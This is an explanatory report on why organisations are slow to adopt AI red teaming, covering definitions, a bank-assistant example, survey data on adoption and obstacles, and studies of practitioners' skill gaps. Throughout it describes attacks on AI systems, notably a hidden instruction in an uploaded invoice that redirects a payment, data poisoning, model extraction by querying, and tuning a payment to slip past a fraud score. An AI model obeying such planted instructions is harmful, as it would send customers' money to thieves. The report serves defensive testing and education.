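# Barriers to adopting AI red teaming in organisations

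## What is AI red teaming, and whom does it involve in a company?

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system, or provoking it into failure, to find weaknesses so that somebody can fix them. The red team, who may be employees or outsiders, carry out the attacks. The blue team, often the developers who built the system, defend and repair it. The usual targets today are chatbots and other products built on large language models, but red teams also test image classifiers, fraud detectors and agents (AI systems that take actions such as sending email or moving money).

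An October 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, defined red teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (quoted in Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*). The order added that dedicated teams usually do this work with adversarial methods. Participants at a December 2024 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, but some practitioners apply the term to safety tests in which nobody plays an attacker. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice at Microsoft that fits this looser usage, in which the red team imitates both scammers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

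### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red teaming" to an early nineteenth-century Prussian army tabletop game, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same colours in its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers and had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder would. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up red teams to challenge the military's own assumptions and plans. The term therefore already had two meanings when people began applying it to AI, simulating an intrusion and challenging an organisation's own thinking, and people still disagree about which one companies should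 adopt.

Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security flaws and ways to fool classifiers. Two years later, Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Few people in AI outside the military and cybersecurity knew the term "red teaming" until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON attacked leading developers' language models in a public exercise.

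### What the testers look for

As an example of what a red team might target, suppose a bank builds a customer-service assistant on a commercial language model. The assistant reads payslips, invoices and letters that customers upload, looks up their accounts, answers their questions and can prepare payments.

Some attacks on such a product fall under adversarial machine learning, the study of how models can be attacked through their inputs or training data and how to defend them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts these attacks partly by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters some of the examples the model learns from. A fraudster could poison the bank's assistant by planting false conversations in the records used to train it.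 Evasion happens after release, when the attacker changes an input slightly so that the model misreads it. For example, a few marks on a stop sign can cause a car's camera system to classify it as a speed-limit sign. Other attacks extract private information from a model, including pieces of its training data.

Prompt injection hides instructions in text that the AI system reads, so that the system follows the attacker's wishes. In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a scammer sends an email containing a hidden command, and an assistant that summarises the email includes a malicious link in its summary. The attack works because language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the material they are processing. At the bank, an invoice could contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the payee's account number. The customer who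 uploads the invoice would be the victim and would see nothing odd.

AI red teams also test for harm that occurs without an attacker. For example, when a customer three months behind on the mortgage asks what to do, an assistant might confidently recommend something that puts the house at risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when an attacker has worked to extract it, and they criticise most safety research for assuming an attacker. Their team has played bereaved and suicidal users in long conversations with chatbots. It has also sent an image generator prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss" 50 times each, to count how often each gender appeared.

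When an AI system can act, testing only its text is not enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that passes a test for harmful text but fails one for harmful actions, because it answers politely while leaking data through one of its software tools. The bank's testers therefore have to read the assistant's payment log as well as its replies.

### How this differs from a penetration test

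Many companies already pay for penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a computer system and report the weaknesses they find. These weaknesses are usually easy to reproduce and explain, and their severity is fairly clear. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that when a red team gets a harmful answer from a language model, it may not know why the prompt worked or how often it would work again, and people may disagree about whether the answer was harmful.

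Because results vary from run to run, one clean run is very weak evidence of safety, although a hurried team will accept it. Suppose the hidden instruction in the invoice has an independent 1-in-50 chance of succeeding on each attempt. A tester who tries it once has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who tries it ten times still has about an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power). It takes about 150 tries to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If 5,000 customers upload that invoice, the system will prepare a payment to a thief for around 100 of them.

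The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a creative-writing assistant with a tool that summarises patient records. A made-up figure does little harm in a short story, but at a bank it could be a customer's overdraft limit.

Repairs differ too, though people sometimes exaggerate the difference. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out that a small code change often closes an ordinary security hole, while many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. They add that security engineers have dealt with unfixable flaws before, including Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. Engineers patched the attacks they knew, made new ones harder and put other defences around the weak part. Security specialists will find that approach familiar, but judging whether advice to an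 indebted customer was harmful is a different skill that penetration testers don't necessarily have.

### Four steps, and who must act at each

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it, and drew a four-step workflow from their accounts: hypothesise the risks, design the tests, run them, and propose repairs. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience. Singh and colleagues found four different steps in public exercises and other experiments, beginning with assembling a group and giving it access to the system, with no separate step for working out the risks beforehand. Ren and colleagues' workflow is more useful for a company because people in most of the different jobs have to work together on its first step.

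At the bank, the team starts hypothesising risks before anyone types a prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the possible damage and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The product manager, who decides what the assistant must do and in which order the team builds it, has to name the outcomes the bank cannot accept, such as a payment to a stranger. The machine-learning engineer, who adapts the model and connects it to the bank's other software, lists what the assistant can read and change. The security specialist uses this information to write a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want and what access they have. Here it would include a fraudster who never touches the bank's computers and only sends invoices to its customers. A domain expert, someone who knows the field in which people will use the system, adds harms that could occur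 without a fraudster. At the bank, this might be a colleague who deals with mortgage arrears.

In practice, AI red teaming is often incomplete. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) frequently did not specify who was at risk ("risk for whom"), and this omission carried over into their test data and scoring. Ren and colleagues heard of industry testers who took their hypotheses from developers' hints or a manager's checklist.

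The red team leads the design of the tests. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists the decisions to make at this stage, including who should do the testing, which version of the model or system they may use and in what form they should report their findings. The bank's red team must also decide how many times to repeat each test. The machine-learning engineer prepares a copy of the assistant with fictitious customers, so that a successful attack moves no real money, and the security specialist writes down which systems the testers may touch. CSET suggests also testing a version without its safeguards, which would show the bank how much the safeguards contribute.

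Software can do part of this work. Automated red teaming typically uses one model to write the attacks and another to judge the responses of the system under test, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). The bank hardly needs a judge for the invoice attack, since the payment log shows whether the account number changed. Mortgage advice is harder to judge. Microsoft's team found that AI judges cope with simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. The arrears expert therefore has to write down what a harmful answer looks like, with examples.

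The red team does most of the testing. Its members upload the invoice 150 times in several variants, change their approach when the assistant refuses, and pose as worried borrowers in long conversations. If the hidden instruction works three times, the blue team checks whether the bank's monitoring detected any of the successful attacks. The arrears expert reads the conversations and marks the bad advice. The product manager has little to do at this stage except make sure the 150 runs aren't cut to ten to meet the release date.

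Everyone takes part again in proposing repairs. The machine-learning engineer, now on the blue team, can train the model to ignore commands inside documents. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that such measures reduce the risk without removing it, and that designers should assume a language model may produce any output once it has read untrusted text. The security specialist makes a sturdier repair outside the model by having the bank's app show every new payee on a separate screen, where the customer must confirm it. The arrears expert decides when the assistant should hand a borrower over to a human adviser, and the product manager decides whether to delay the release. Then the red team attacks again, because a repair can fail or create a new vulnerability. Microsoft went through several such rounds with its Phi-3 language models.

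Companies differ in who handles the fixes after red teaming. Microsoft's red team only finds the problems, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an organisation about to deploy an agent for email and payments, where the security team decides on the countermeasures. Several of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed both attacked the system and proposed the fixes. Merging the roles takes fewer staff but can leave nobody independent to check the fixes.

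### One model or the whole system?

Majumdar and colleagues think most of this activity is too narrow. They argue that red teaming began as a way to think critically about a whole plan, but in generative AI has shrunk to a hunt for flaws in single models. They think a red team should also examine the surrounding software, the people who use it, the company's incentives and the original decision to use AI. At the bank, a red team with a narrow remit would try to make the language model misbehave in a chat window. Under the broader approach, the team would also ask why the assistant can prepare payments, and whether employees who approve its work have stopped reading it.

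Their position paper doesn't count what companies actually test, but others support its diagnosis. CSET also concluded that most exercises examine a model in isolation, because testers have limited time. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported a conventional software exploit. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, however, and Microsoft is a clear exception. In one operation, its testers used prompt injection to discover a product's internal functions and then to generate a script that called them. They ran the script to extract private user data. In another operation, they got in through an outdated video-processing component and didn't need to fool a model.

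Researchers agree less about the solution. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of cyber red teaming, since attackers take the easiest way into a system, whether or not it involves a model. They reject the opposing view that AI differs in kind from other software and that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Majumdar and colleagues also want to borrow from cybersecurity, but concede that its methods may not transfer fully to probabilistic systems. For security, the case for testing the whole system seems strong, because the bank's worst outcome requires both a model that can be tricked and a payment function, and a test of either alone would miss it. It is less clear whether a red team should also question the company's incentives. That work is valuable, but it needs a mandate from senior management that few testers are likely to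 have.

### Levels of adoption

A company that says it "does red teaming" may mean anything from one afternoon of hostile prompts to a permanent team. It helps to distinguish four levels of adoption.

| Level | What the company does | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| No testing | Checks that the product works, and attacks nothing | Staff confirm that the assistant reads payslips correctly |
| Single test before release | Attacks the finished product once | A red team spends a week on the assistant shortly before launch |
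| Repeated testing | Attacks the product again after repairs and major changes | The red team returns whenever the bank switches to a new model |
| Testing throughout development | Involves a red team from the first idea until the product's withdrawal | The red team questions the payment function before anyone builds it |

Many of the teams that Ren and colleagues studied seem to fall near the single-test end of the range, since most interviewees described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software. CSET objects to stopping there because an exercise captures a model at one moment, and the model, its safeguards and the testers all change afterwards. At the other end of the range, Majumdar and colleagues name seven stages at which a red team has work to do: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Even retirement would matter to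 the bank, which would have to decide what to do with years of customers' payslips when it switched the assistant off.

The levels measure how often and how early a company tests, but not how widely. For example, a bank could attack its language model every week without ever testing how it handles an uploaded invoice.

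## How many organisations red team their AI systems, and what do they say holds them back?

The available surveys do not sort companies into those four levels. Most use vaguer questions, such as whether a company tests its AI at all, and the results range from 6% of education organisations in one survey to 96% of large American companies in another. The results on obstacles are more consistent. Lack of knowledge comes first in the two surveys that rank obstacles, although the share of respondents who cite money is 17% in one and 48% in the other.

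### Interviews at 28 organisations in 2020

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) provides the historical baseline, from before ChatGPT existed. Microsoft staff interviewed the developer in charge of building machine-learning models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. At some organisations, one person did both jobs. Eighteen of the 28 had more than 1,000 employees, and most worked in fields such as cybersecurity, health care, banking and government, where people already took security seriously.

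Twenty-two organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and were looking for guidance. Three said they did secure them, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction gives the result as 25 out of 28, apparently by counting the government bodies as a no, but the findings give 22 out of 25. It is also slightly unclear what the 22 represents, because a table in the paper lists the same organisations as not securing their systems, and a team can lack good tools and still take some precautions.

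Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, whose main worries were targeted phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow had already undergone rigorous security testing because big companies published them. One organisation that rented its machine learning from a cloud provider expected the provider to deal with the problem.

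One interviewee, an engineer, did not expect any system to be immune to attack, but wanted to know how it would perform under attack, how it might fail and what the worst outcome would be. Red teaming is meant to answer those questions. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning of the training data. The interviewers suspected that this was because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse in 2016. Kumar and colleagues proposed a shared catalogue of attacks modelled on the one MITRE kept for ordinary hacking, which Microsoft and MITRE later created as ATLAS.

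The study did not count the organisations that did red teaming, so it can't supply a starting percentage for a trend. Kumar and colleagues described the red teaming of machine-learning systems as unexplored by anyone except Facebook, which is odd, since Microsoft dates its own AI red team to 2018. They also left out startups, and most of the organisations they interviewed operated in the United States or Europe. The interviews are still good evidence of what informed people at fairly advanced organisations did not know in 2020.

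### How many test their AI now?

The highest recent figures come from Pentera (2026), a company that sells automated penetration testing. For its *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark*, a research firm surveyed 300 security chiefs and other senior executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees in December 2025. When asked where they direct pentesters during a penetration test, 52% included their AI systems. When asked which AI-related threats they tested "as part of your red teaming or offensive security program", 68% selected prompt injection or similar manipulation of a language model, and only 4% reported testing no AI scenarios.

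The same 300 executives gave both sets of answers, which don't fit together well. Part of the gap between 52% and 96% arises because the most popular scenario, at 72%, was phishing and impersonation with AI-generated material, which targets employees and can happen at a company with no AI of its own. That does not explain why more executives test prompt injection than send testers to their AI systems. Perhaps some keep red-team exercises separate from penetration tests, or perhaps respondents counted even minor testing when filling in an eight-minute survey. The bank from the earlier example could honestly tick "prompt injection" after a contractor had typed a dozen hostile prompts into its assistant. Some companies also have a reason to count minimal checks as tests, since 44% of the executives said their cyber insurer required proof that they had penetration-tested their AI.

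A second survey gives much lower numbers. Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025) draws on 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders in ten industries, nearly all at organisations with 1,000 or more employees. Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling and tracking sensitive data, collected the answers in the last quarter of 2025. It also published short briefs on single industries. The education brief, *Data Security and Compliance Risk*, reports that only 6% of education organisations had red teamed their AI.

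That brief also says that only 17 respondents were from education, so the 6% represents one organisation. Even if Kiteworks had drawn the 17 at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from almost zero to about 29%, which includes the average for all industries. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* repeated the 6% without giving the sample size, and its headline described the figure as 6% of "student-facing systems", although the survey had not counted systems.

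Kiteworks' manufacturing brief reports a red-teaming rate of 7%, or two of 27 respondents, compared with 30% in financial services, 34% in technology and 55% in defence and security. The brief doesn't give the number of respondents for the other three industries, and the 55% could represent as few as six people out of 11. Defence contractors plausibly test more than schools do, but these samples are too small, or their sizes too uncertain, to show by how much.

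The education brief lists two averages for all industries, 24% for "AI red-teaming" and 18% for "red-teaming cadence", without explaining the difference. The manufacturing figure uses the second measure. If "cadence" means a regular schedule, a manufacturer that had red-teamed its AI only once, before release, would be counted among the 93% that Kiteworks says have never done so. Kiteworks discloses that it used AI to analyse the data and help write the report, and warns that this can introduce errors.

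In one comparison based on larger groups, 39% of organisations affected by the EU's AI Act had red teamed their AI, compared with 16% of the others, according to a Kiteworks summary of its data. Legal duties may explain some of that difference, but companies covered by the Act are also more likely to be international and to have larger security departments.

BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports an older figure in the same range, from a survey of more than 100 senior security leaders in the US and EU by SandboxAQ, another security vendor. It found that 28% of their organisations had completed a full AI-specific security assessment, though some of these assessments may have involved only a review of documents, without any attack on the system.

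### Using AI to attack is a different activity

The SANS Institute (2026), which trains security staff, surveyed 536 practitioners and announced that red teaming had "moved from minority to majority practice in a single year", with 61% now using AI in red-team work. These practitioners use AI as a tool to attack a target, which may be an ordinary office network, so the figure doesn't show how many organisations red team their AI systems. For example, it would include a tester at a bank who asks a chatbot to write a phishing email to branch staff, even if nobody has tested the bank's customer-service assistant.

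The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, likewise lists red teaming among the tasks for which security teams have adopted AI. Such surveys can leave out the security of an organisation's own AI. The SANS Institute, for example, asked senior leaders whether their priority had moved towards using AI for defence or towards protecting against AI-enabled threats. Sixty-three per cent chose defence and 16% chose protection, but neither option covers a company's worry that someone might trick its own chatbot.

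### What respondents say holds them back

Pentera asked executives, "What are your 2 biggest barriers to securing your AI ecosystem today?" Half chose a lack of expertise inside the company, 48% chose poor visibility of where the company used AI, and 36% chose a lack of dedicated security tools. In the answer closest to red teaming, 30% said that methods for testing AI were still unclear. Only 17% chose limited budget.

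Budget is a much bigger obstacle in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index. Knowledge gaps again rank first among the obstacles to putting responsible AI into practice, followed by budget constraints at 48% and regulatory uncertainty at 41%. "Responsible AI" covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security.

PwC, which sells consulting, polled 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries in the largest of the recent surveys. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, reports that 52% named adversarial AI attacks, which Muncaster takes to mean attacks on AI systems, as the biggest gap in their preparedness. Among chief information security officers, 44% put workforce skills in overseeing AI among the main barriers to giving AI agents more autonomy. This barrier affects the testing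 of AI only indirectly.

| Survey | What the obstacle stands in the way of | Knowledge or skills | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentera | Securing the company's AI (respondents chose two answers) | 50% | 17% |
| Stanford HAI | Putting responsible AI into practice | 59% | 48% |
| PwC, in Muncaster | Giving AI agents more autonomy | 44% | No comparable figure |

No row of this table concerns red teaming itself, but respondents report a lack of knowledge whichever question they are asked. Sivesind (2024) describes an earlier survey by O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books and training, in which 33.9% of more than 1,300 technology professionals reported a shortage of AI security skills, particularly with newer weaknesses such as prompt injection. Together with the five organisations out of 28 in 2020, these results make lack of knowledge the best-supported obstacle in the surveys, whatever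 its causes.

Some people may also see little to test for. O'Reilly surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026, and Markovic (2026), in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*, reports that only 11% were worried about prompt injection. By comparison, 49% were worried about data leaking through commercial AI tools, and the same share about colleagues trusting unchecked AI output. Mike Loukides, O'Reilly's vice president of content strategy, thinks 11% is too low and points to research in which roughly one résumé in a hundred contained hidden text meant to fool AI software. The 11% probably differs from PwC's 52% largely because of who answered and what they had in mind. An executive can rate the company as unprepared for attacks on AI while its security staff are busy dealing with employees who paste customer data into chatbots.

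Pentera's respondents could choose among expertise, visibility, tools, methods, budget, staff numbers and low priority as barriers, or say they had none. The options did not include nobody being responsible for the work, the release date coming first or developers resenting the testers, so the survey can't show how common those problems are.

Answers to other survey questions suggest that unclear or divided responsibility is common. At 56% of the companies Pentera surveyed, several teams shared responsibility for securing AI, and only 20% gave it to the security team alone. PwC's respondents split over who was accountable for AI risk: 29% named the technology function, 26% a dedicated AI leader or team, and 17% the security chief. Zeltser and a fellow practitioner, Sounil Yu, surveyed over 300 security professionals (Zeltser, 2026, *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report*).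 One in eight said that several leaders shared accountability for AI security decisions with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't settled who was accountable. This second group was about twice as likely as people whose security chief was accountable to report no dedicated protection for any of their AI. Zeltser notes that the group was small, and an organisation that has barely started with AI might well lack both an owner and any protection.

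### Why is budget 17% in one survey and 48% in another?

The simplest reason is that Pentera allowed only two answers. Its percentages add up to 199%, so nearly everyone gave two, and executives would choose budget only if they thought it a bigger problem than expertise or visibility. If half of them had serious trouble finding money, but two-thirds of that half thought two other problems were worse, budget would score only 17%. A low score therefore means that money is rarely among the top two problems, which is a weaker claim than Pentera's conclusion that the challenges are "not budget-driven".

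The respondents also differ. The executives Pentera surveyed work at companies that spend an average of $2.48 million a year on security, excluding salaries, with about $300,000 of that going to penetration tests. Many of them presumably help to set those budgets. An engineer at the same company who asked for two weeks of testing and got two days might answer differently. AI security is also not a visible cost for most of the executives, because 78% pay for it out of broader security budgets and only 1% have a separate budget line.

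Expertise and budget also overlap as barriers. A company that can't find an AI security specialist at the salary it offers could truthfully report either one. Of the executives Pentera surveyed, 64% expected AI to raise their security spending in 2026 without adding any staff, so money for software may be easier to get than money for people. PwC found that 84% of security and finance leaders expected larger budgets, though this does not guarantee any money for red teaming.

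Smaller or poorer organisations could be in a different position, but there is little evidence. Kiteworks attributes the low figure for education to a lack of resources, but this is the company's interpretation, as its brief includes no answers from the 17 respondents about their reasons.

The surveys' sponsors have a commercial interest in the results. Pentera sells testing tools, so it benefits from a finding that customers have the money but lack skills and tools. HackerOne offers AI red teaming by outside researchers, and Digitalisation World's *Nearly half of security professionals agree GenAI is their biggest security risk* reports HackerOne's finding that 68% of 500 security professionals consider an external, unbiased review the most effective way to find AI safety and security problems. These interests don't make the figures false, and sponsors are more likely to influence the choice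 of questions and answer options than the arithmetic. Pentera publishes its questions and describes its sample, so readers can see where the 17% comes from.

All these surveys also depend on what respondents know about their own organisations. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026), a follow-up survey of 459 professionals, found that 49% could not name the system their organisation used to collect security logs without asking a colleague, and 41% could not name the standard that auditors applied to them. Such respondents may not know whether another department has red teamed an AI system.

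### What can be said about the extent of adoption

A reasonable guess is that between a fifth and a half of large organisations had run tests aimed at their own AI by the end of 2025. The lower end comes from Kiteworks' mixed international sample and the upper end from Pentera's sample of very large American companies. Pentera's 68% for prompt injection could mean that the true share among such companies is higher, but it is too hard to reconcile with the 52% to be strong evidence.

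Adoption of AI red teaming has very likely risen, because so many more companies now have a language model to attack, but these surveys can't measure the rise. The 2020 finding that three of 25 organisations secured their machine learning isn't comparable with Pentera's 52%, because the questions, the kinds of organisation and the technology are different. Kiteworks' 2026 follow-up doesn't provide a second measurement, because red teaming is not among the 19 AI governance capabilities it scored. The newest surveys provide more evidence of worry than of testing, as does a World Economic Forum figure quoted by Kiteworks, that 87% of cyber leaders called AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025.

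These surveys include almost no small companies. Pentera surveyed none with fewer than 3,000 employees, and 97% of the organisations in Kiteworks' first survey had at least 1,000. The percentages leave out startups that build their whole product on someone else's model, even though such startups may have no dedicated security staff.

Some organisations that had never red teamed their AI may have had little worth attacking yet. Only 64% of the organisations in Kiteworks' 2026 survey had AI in production, and 82% of the companies in Pentera's survey had limited it to selected teams or pilots. The adoption figures also don't measure how thoroughly companies tested their AI or whether anyone fixed the problems the testers found.

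## Why do engineers and security staff lack the skills?

An executive who reports a lack of AI security expertise could mean that the people who build machine-learning models know little about security, or that security specialists know little about models. Both are usually true, so a company can employ many people from each group and still have nobody who can red team its AI. Kumar and colleagues found both groups unprepared in 2020.

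Most of the research is about the people who build models. There is less evidence about security specialists, and much of it comes from a literature review, job advertisements and the opinions of people in the industry.

### What an AI red teamer must be able to do

Sinha and colleagues advise security specialists on how to test AI, and they advise AI red teams on what to borrow from security. The table applies much of that advice to the bank's customer-service assistant. Its last column gives a rough judgement of who is likely to have each ability already.

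| Ability | At the bank | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Write a threat model and keep to it | Describe a fraudster who can send invoices but cannot log in | Security specialists |
| Attack a model through what it reads or learns from | Hide an instruction in an invoice | AI researchers, some machine-learning engineers |
| Attack the software around the model | Look for a way to call the payment function directly | Security specialists |
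| Measure a failure that comes and goes | Upload the invoice 150 times and report how often the attack works | Data scientists |
| Recognise harm in a specialised field | Spot advice that could cost a borrower the house | Domain experts |
| Agree limits beforehand and report usable findings | List the systems the testers may touch, and show developers how to repeat the attack | Security specialists |
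| Tell a real repair from one that stops only the known attack | Reword the instruction after developers block the old wording | Few people in any group |

Testers still need these skills when they use existing tools. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing AI systems, cites a finding that most security testing frameworks for language models treat each run as an isolated event, although results vary between runs and need analysing together. A tester who uses such a framework has to do the statistical analysis separately.

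The rarest skill may be judging whether a repair works. Some defences hold up against an attacker who studies them and adapts, while others only hide the signals that attack software follows and leave the weakness in place. According to *AI Security Literacy* (2026), a proposal for teaching AI security in schools, only the expert literature explains this distinction.

No single person needs everything in the table. Sinha and colleagues suggest consulting, for example, psychologists about psychological harm and chemists or virologists about weapons. Majumdar and colleagues would add inventiveness in thinking up varied and realistic scenarios, a quality that is harder to hire for.

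### Interviews with 21 people who build models

*Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of why model builders know so little about attacks. The researchers interviewed 21 data scientists, data engineers and people in similar jobs, for 80 minutes on average. They recruited participants through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, with an advertisement that did not mention security or privacy, which matters because people who volunteer for a security study probably know more about security than their colleagues do. The interviewers also avoided both subjects while asking about participants' backgrounds and current projects, to see whether anyone would raise them.

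Nearly half of the participants did not know of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever built a defence against it. Some who thought they knew the term confused it with generative adversarial networks, a method of producing images and other data by training two models against each other.

The interviews took place before most companies built products on language models. The participants forecast sales, estimated property values, classified images and recommended products, usually with models trained on their own or a client's data. An engineer who connects a commercial language model to a bank's payment system does rather different work. The participants were also young, between 23 and 37, and freelancers may differ from permanent staff. The study is therefore good evidence of how people end up not learning the subject, but much weaker evidence of how common this is.

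### How people build models for years without learning about attacks

Many participants initially assumed that security had nothing to do with modelling. They knew that customer data could leak, but did not have the same concern about a model trained on that data. One described computer science and cybersecurity as "completely separate fields". Several became interested after the interviewers explained the attacks, while others still considered the attacks outside their own field.

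Little at work corrected the assumption. More machine learning research is published than anyone can follow, so participants mostly learned what a project, an employer or a degree required. Only one, a data scientist in defence, recalled an assigned task that explicitly covered attacks on models, and even that team had to convince its data suppliers that the threat was real. Elsewhere, clients and managers wrote the requirements, and participants doubted that either had heard of such attacks. Company security training covered topics such as passwords and phishing.

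Only three participants had come across attacks on models at university, all in master's programmes. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Mink and colleagues knew of no professional certificate in the subject, and no course on it at Coursera or Udemy, the online platforms where many participants had learned machine learning.

Participants who looked for more found mainly academic papers. One had to read a paper three or four times to follow it, and the data scientist in defence guessed that only about one practitioner in ten could read them. Blogs and podcasts were easier to follow, but they described attacks without giving remedies. Participants usually asked colleagues about difficult material, but only the data scientist in defence worked with specialists in machine-learning security. Another participant's company held lunchtime talks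 so that teams could learn from each other, but none had been about security.

These causes probably sustain one another. Few people have a reason to write a practical course because no client demands the knowledge. Without courses, a team has no expert to tell clients what to demand. Training alone would not have solved the whole problem, since Mink and colleagues also found unclear responsibility and competing business goals.

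### Plenty of testing, but no attacker

The participants did test their models. One told colleagues to feed a new model any input they liked, and promised a treat to whoever broke it. This resembles red teaming, but participants who tested this way were looking for inputs that might break the model by accident, such as negative numbers, unusual formats or very long sentences. Only one participant had checked a model for weaknesses that an attacker could use, and none monitored a model for attacks after release.

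Participants typically judged their models by accuracy scores, which don't reliably show whether a model can withstand attacks. A fraud model may classify 99% of ordinary payments correctly but miss every payment that a thief has designed to fool it. Its score can still be high because these payments are too rare to affect the average much, or don't appear in the test data at all.

### An engineer's mistake about access

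One engineer in the study worked for a data-science contractor that let outsiders send queries to its models. The engineer had heard of adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion attacks, and found them worrying. But the engineer thought the current risk was small because an attacker would first have to get deep into the company's internal systems and modify the data there.

The reasoning holds for someone who wants to change records in a company's database, but not for adversarial examples, because the attacker only has to change their own input. Suppose a bank's fraud model scores each payment between 0 and 1, blocks anything above 0.7 and shows the score to business customers. A thief with a business account tries to pay £9,000 to a new payee and gets 0.82. Reducing the amount lowers the score to 0.76. Adding a plausible invoice reference lowers it to 0.68, and the payment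 goes through without the thief ever accessing the bank's internal systems.

Hiding the score would slow the thief down, but the thief could still learn by trial and error from seeing only "blocked" or "accepted". The thief could also collect enough answers to train a rough copy of the model and practise on it. Mink and colleagues note that attacks developed on one model can work on others. A limit on repeated, nearly identical requests might stop these attacks, but stronger passwords on the bank's servers would not.

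This engineer still held the misconception after taking security certifications to reassure big clients about data privacy. A participant who worked in banking made a related mistake by trusting the company's security team to stop an attack before it reached the models. That defence would not stop a dishonest client who already had permission to query them.

Similar misunderstandings appeared even when the interviewers defined the attacks and gave examples, and only a detailed discussion cleared them up. A short awareness course could therefore leave people confident in a mistaken understanding of the attacks.

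### Do people know what they say they know?

Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers approached the same question differently. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. They asked each one to draw a machine-learning project and show where an attacker could strike. (The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but says that the pandemic forced them online, so the year is probably a mistake.)

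Most of the 15 participants had doctorates, but five did not mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers asked. Many confused these attacks with ordinary security problems. One participant started to discuss how someone might fool a model and ended up talking about access keys. Another took "backdoor" to mean a tampered software library, though in this field it can mean a hidden trigger planted in a model through its training data. Thirteen mentioned ordinary defences such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned something that would hinder an attack on a model, but they had often introduced it for another reason. For example, several had people checking the system's work and did not think of this as a defence.

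*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners from at least 26 countries. Of these, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of adversarial machine learning. Only 17.3% reported all three. People who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more worried about specific attacks and reported more safeguards at their organisations. Grosse and colleagues take this as support for education, but acknowledge that being worried may instead lead people to learn more.

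The survey relied on respondents' assessments of their own knowledge, which may be unreliable. One of the 15 interviewees claimed to know a lot about adversarial machine learning but associated poisoning with neural networks, although it can affect other kinds of model too. Another claimed no knowledge, then correctly explained how to steal a model by sending it 100,000 images, collecting the answers and training a new model on them. If survey respondents misjudged their knowledge in the same way, some of the 28.7% who said they knew the subject could neither carry out an attack nor stop one.

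The survey's recruitment may have raised the figure further. The researchers approached people in several online communities, apparently including one for a toolkit that defends models against attacks. Nine of the people they contacted looked at the questionnaire and declined, some because they felt they knew too little. However, the respondents did distinguish between attacks. On the whole, they rated an invented attack, in which altered training data deletes the model, as less relevant than the real ones.

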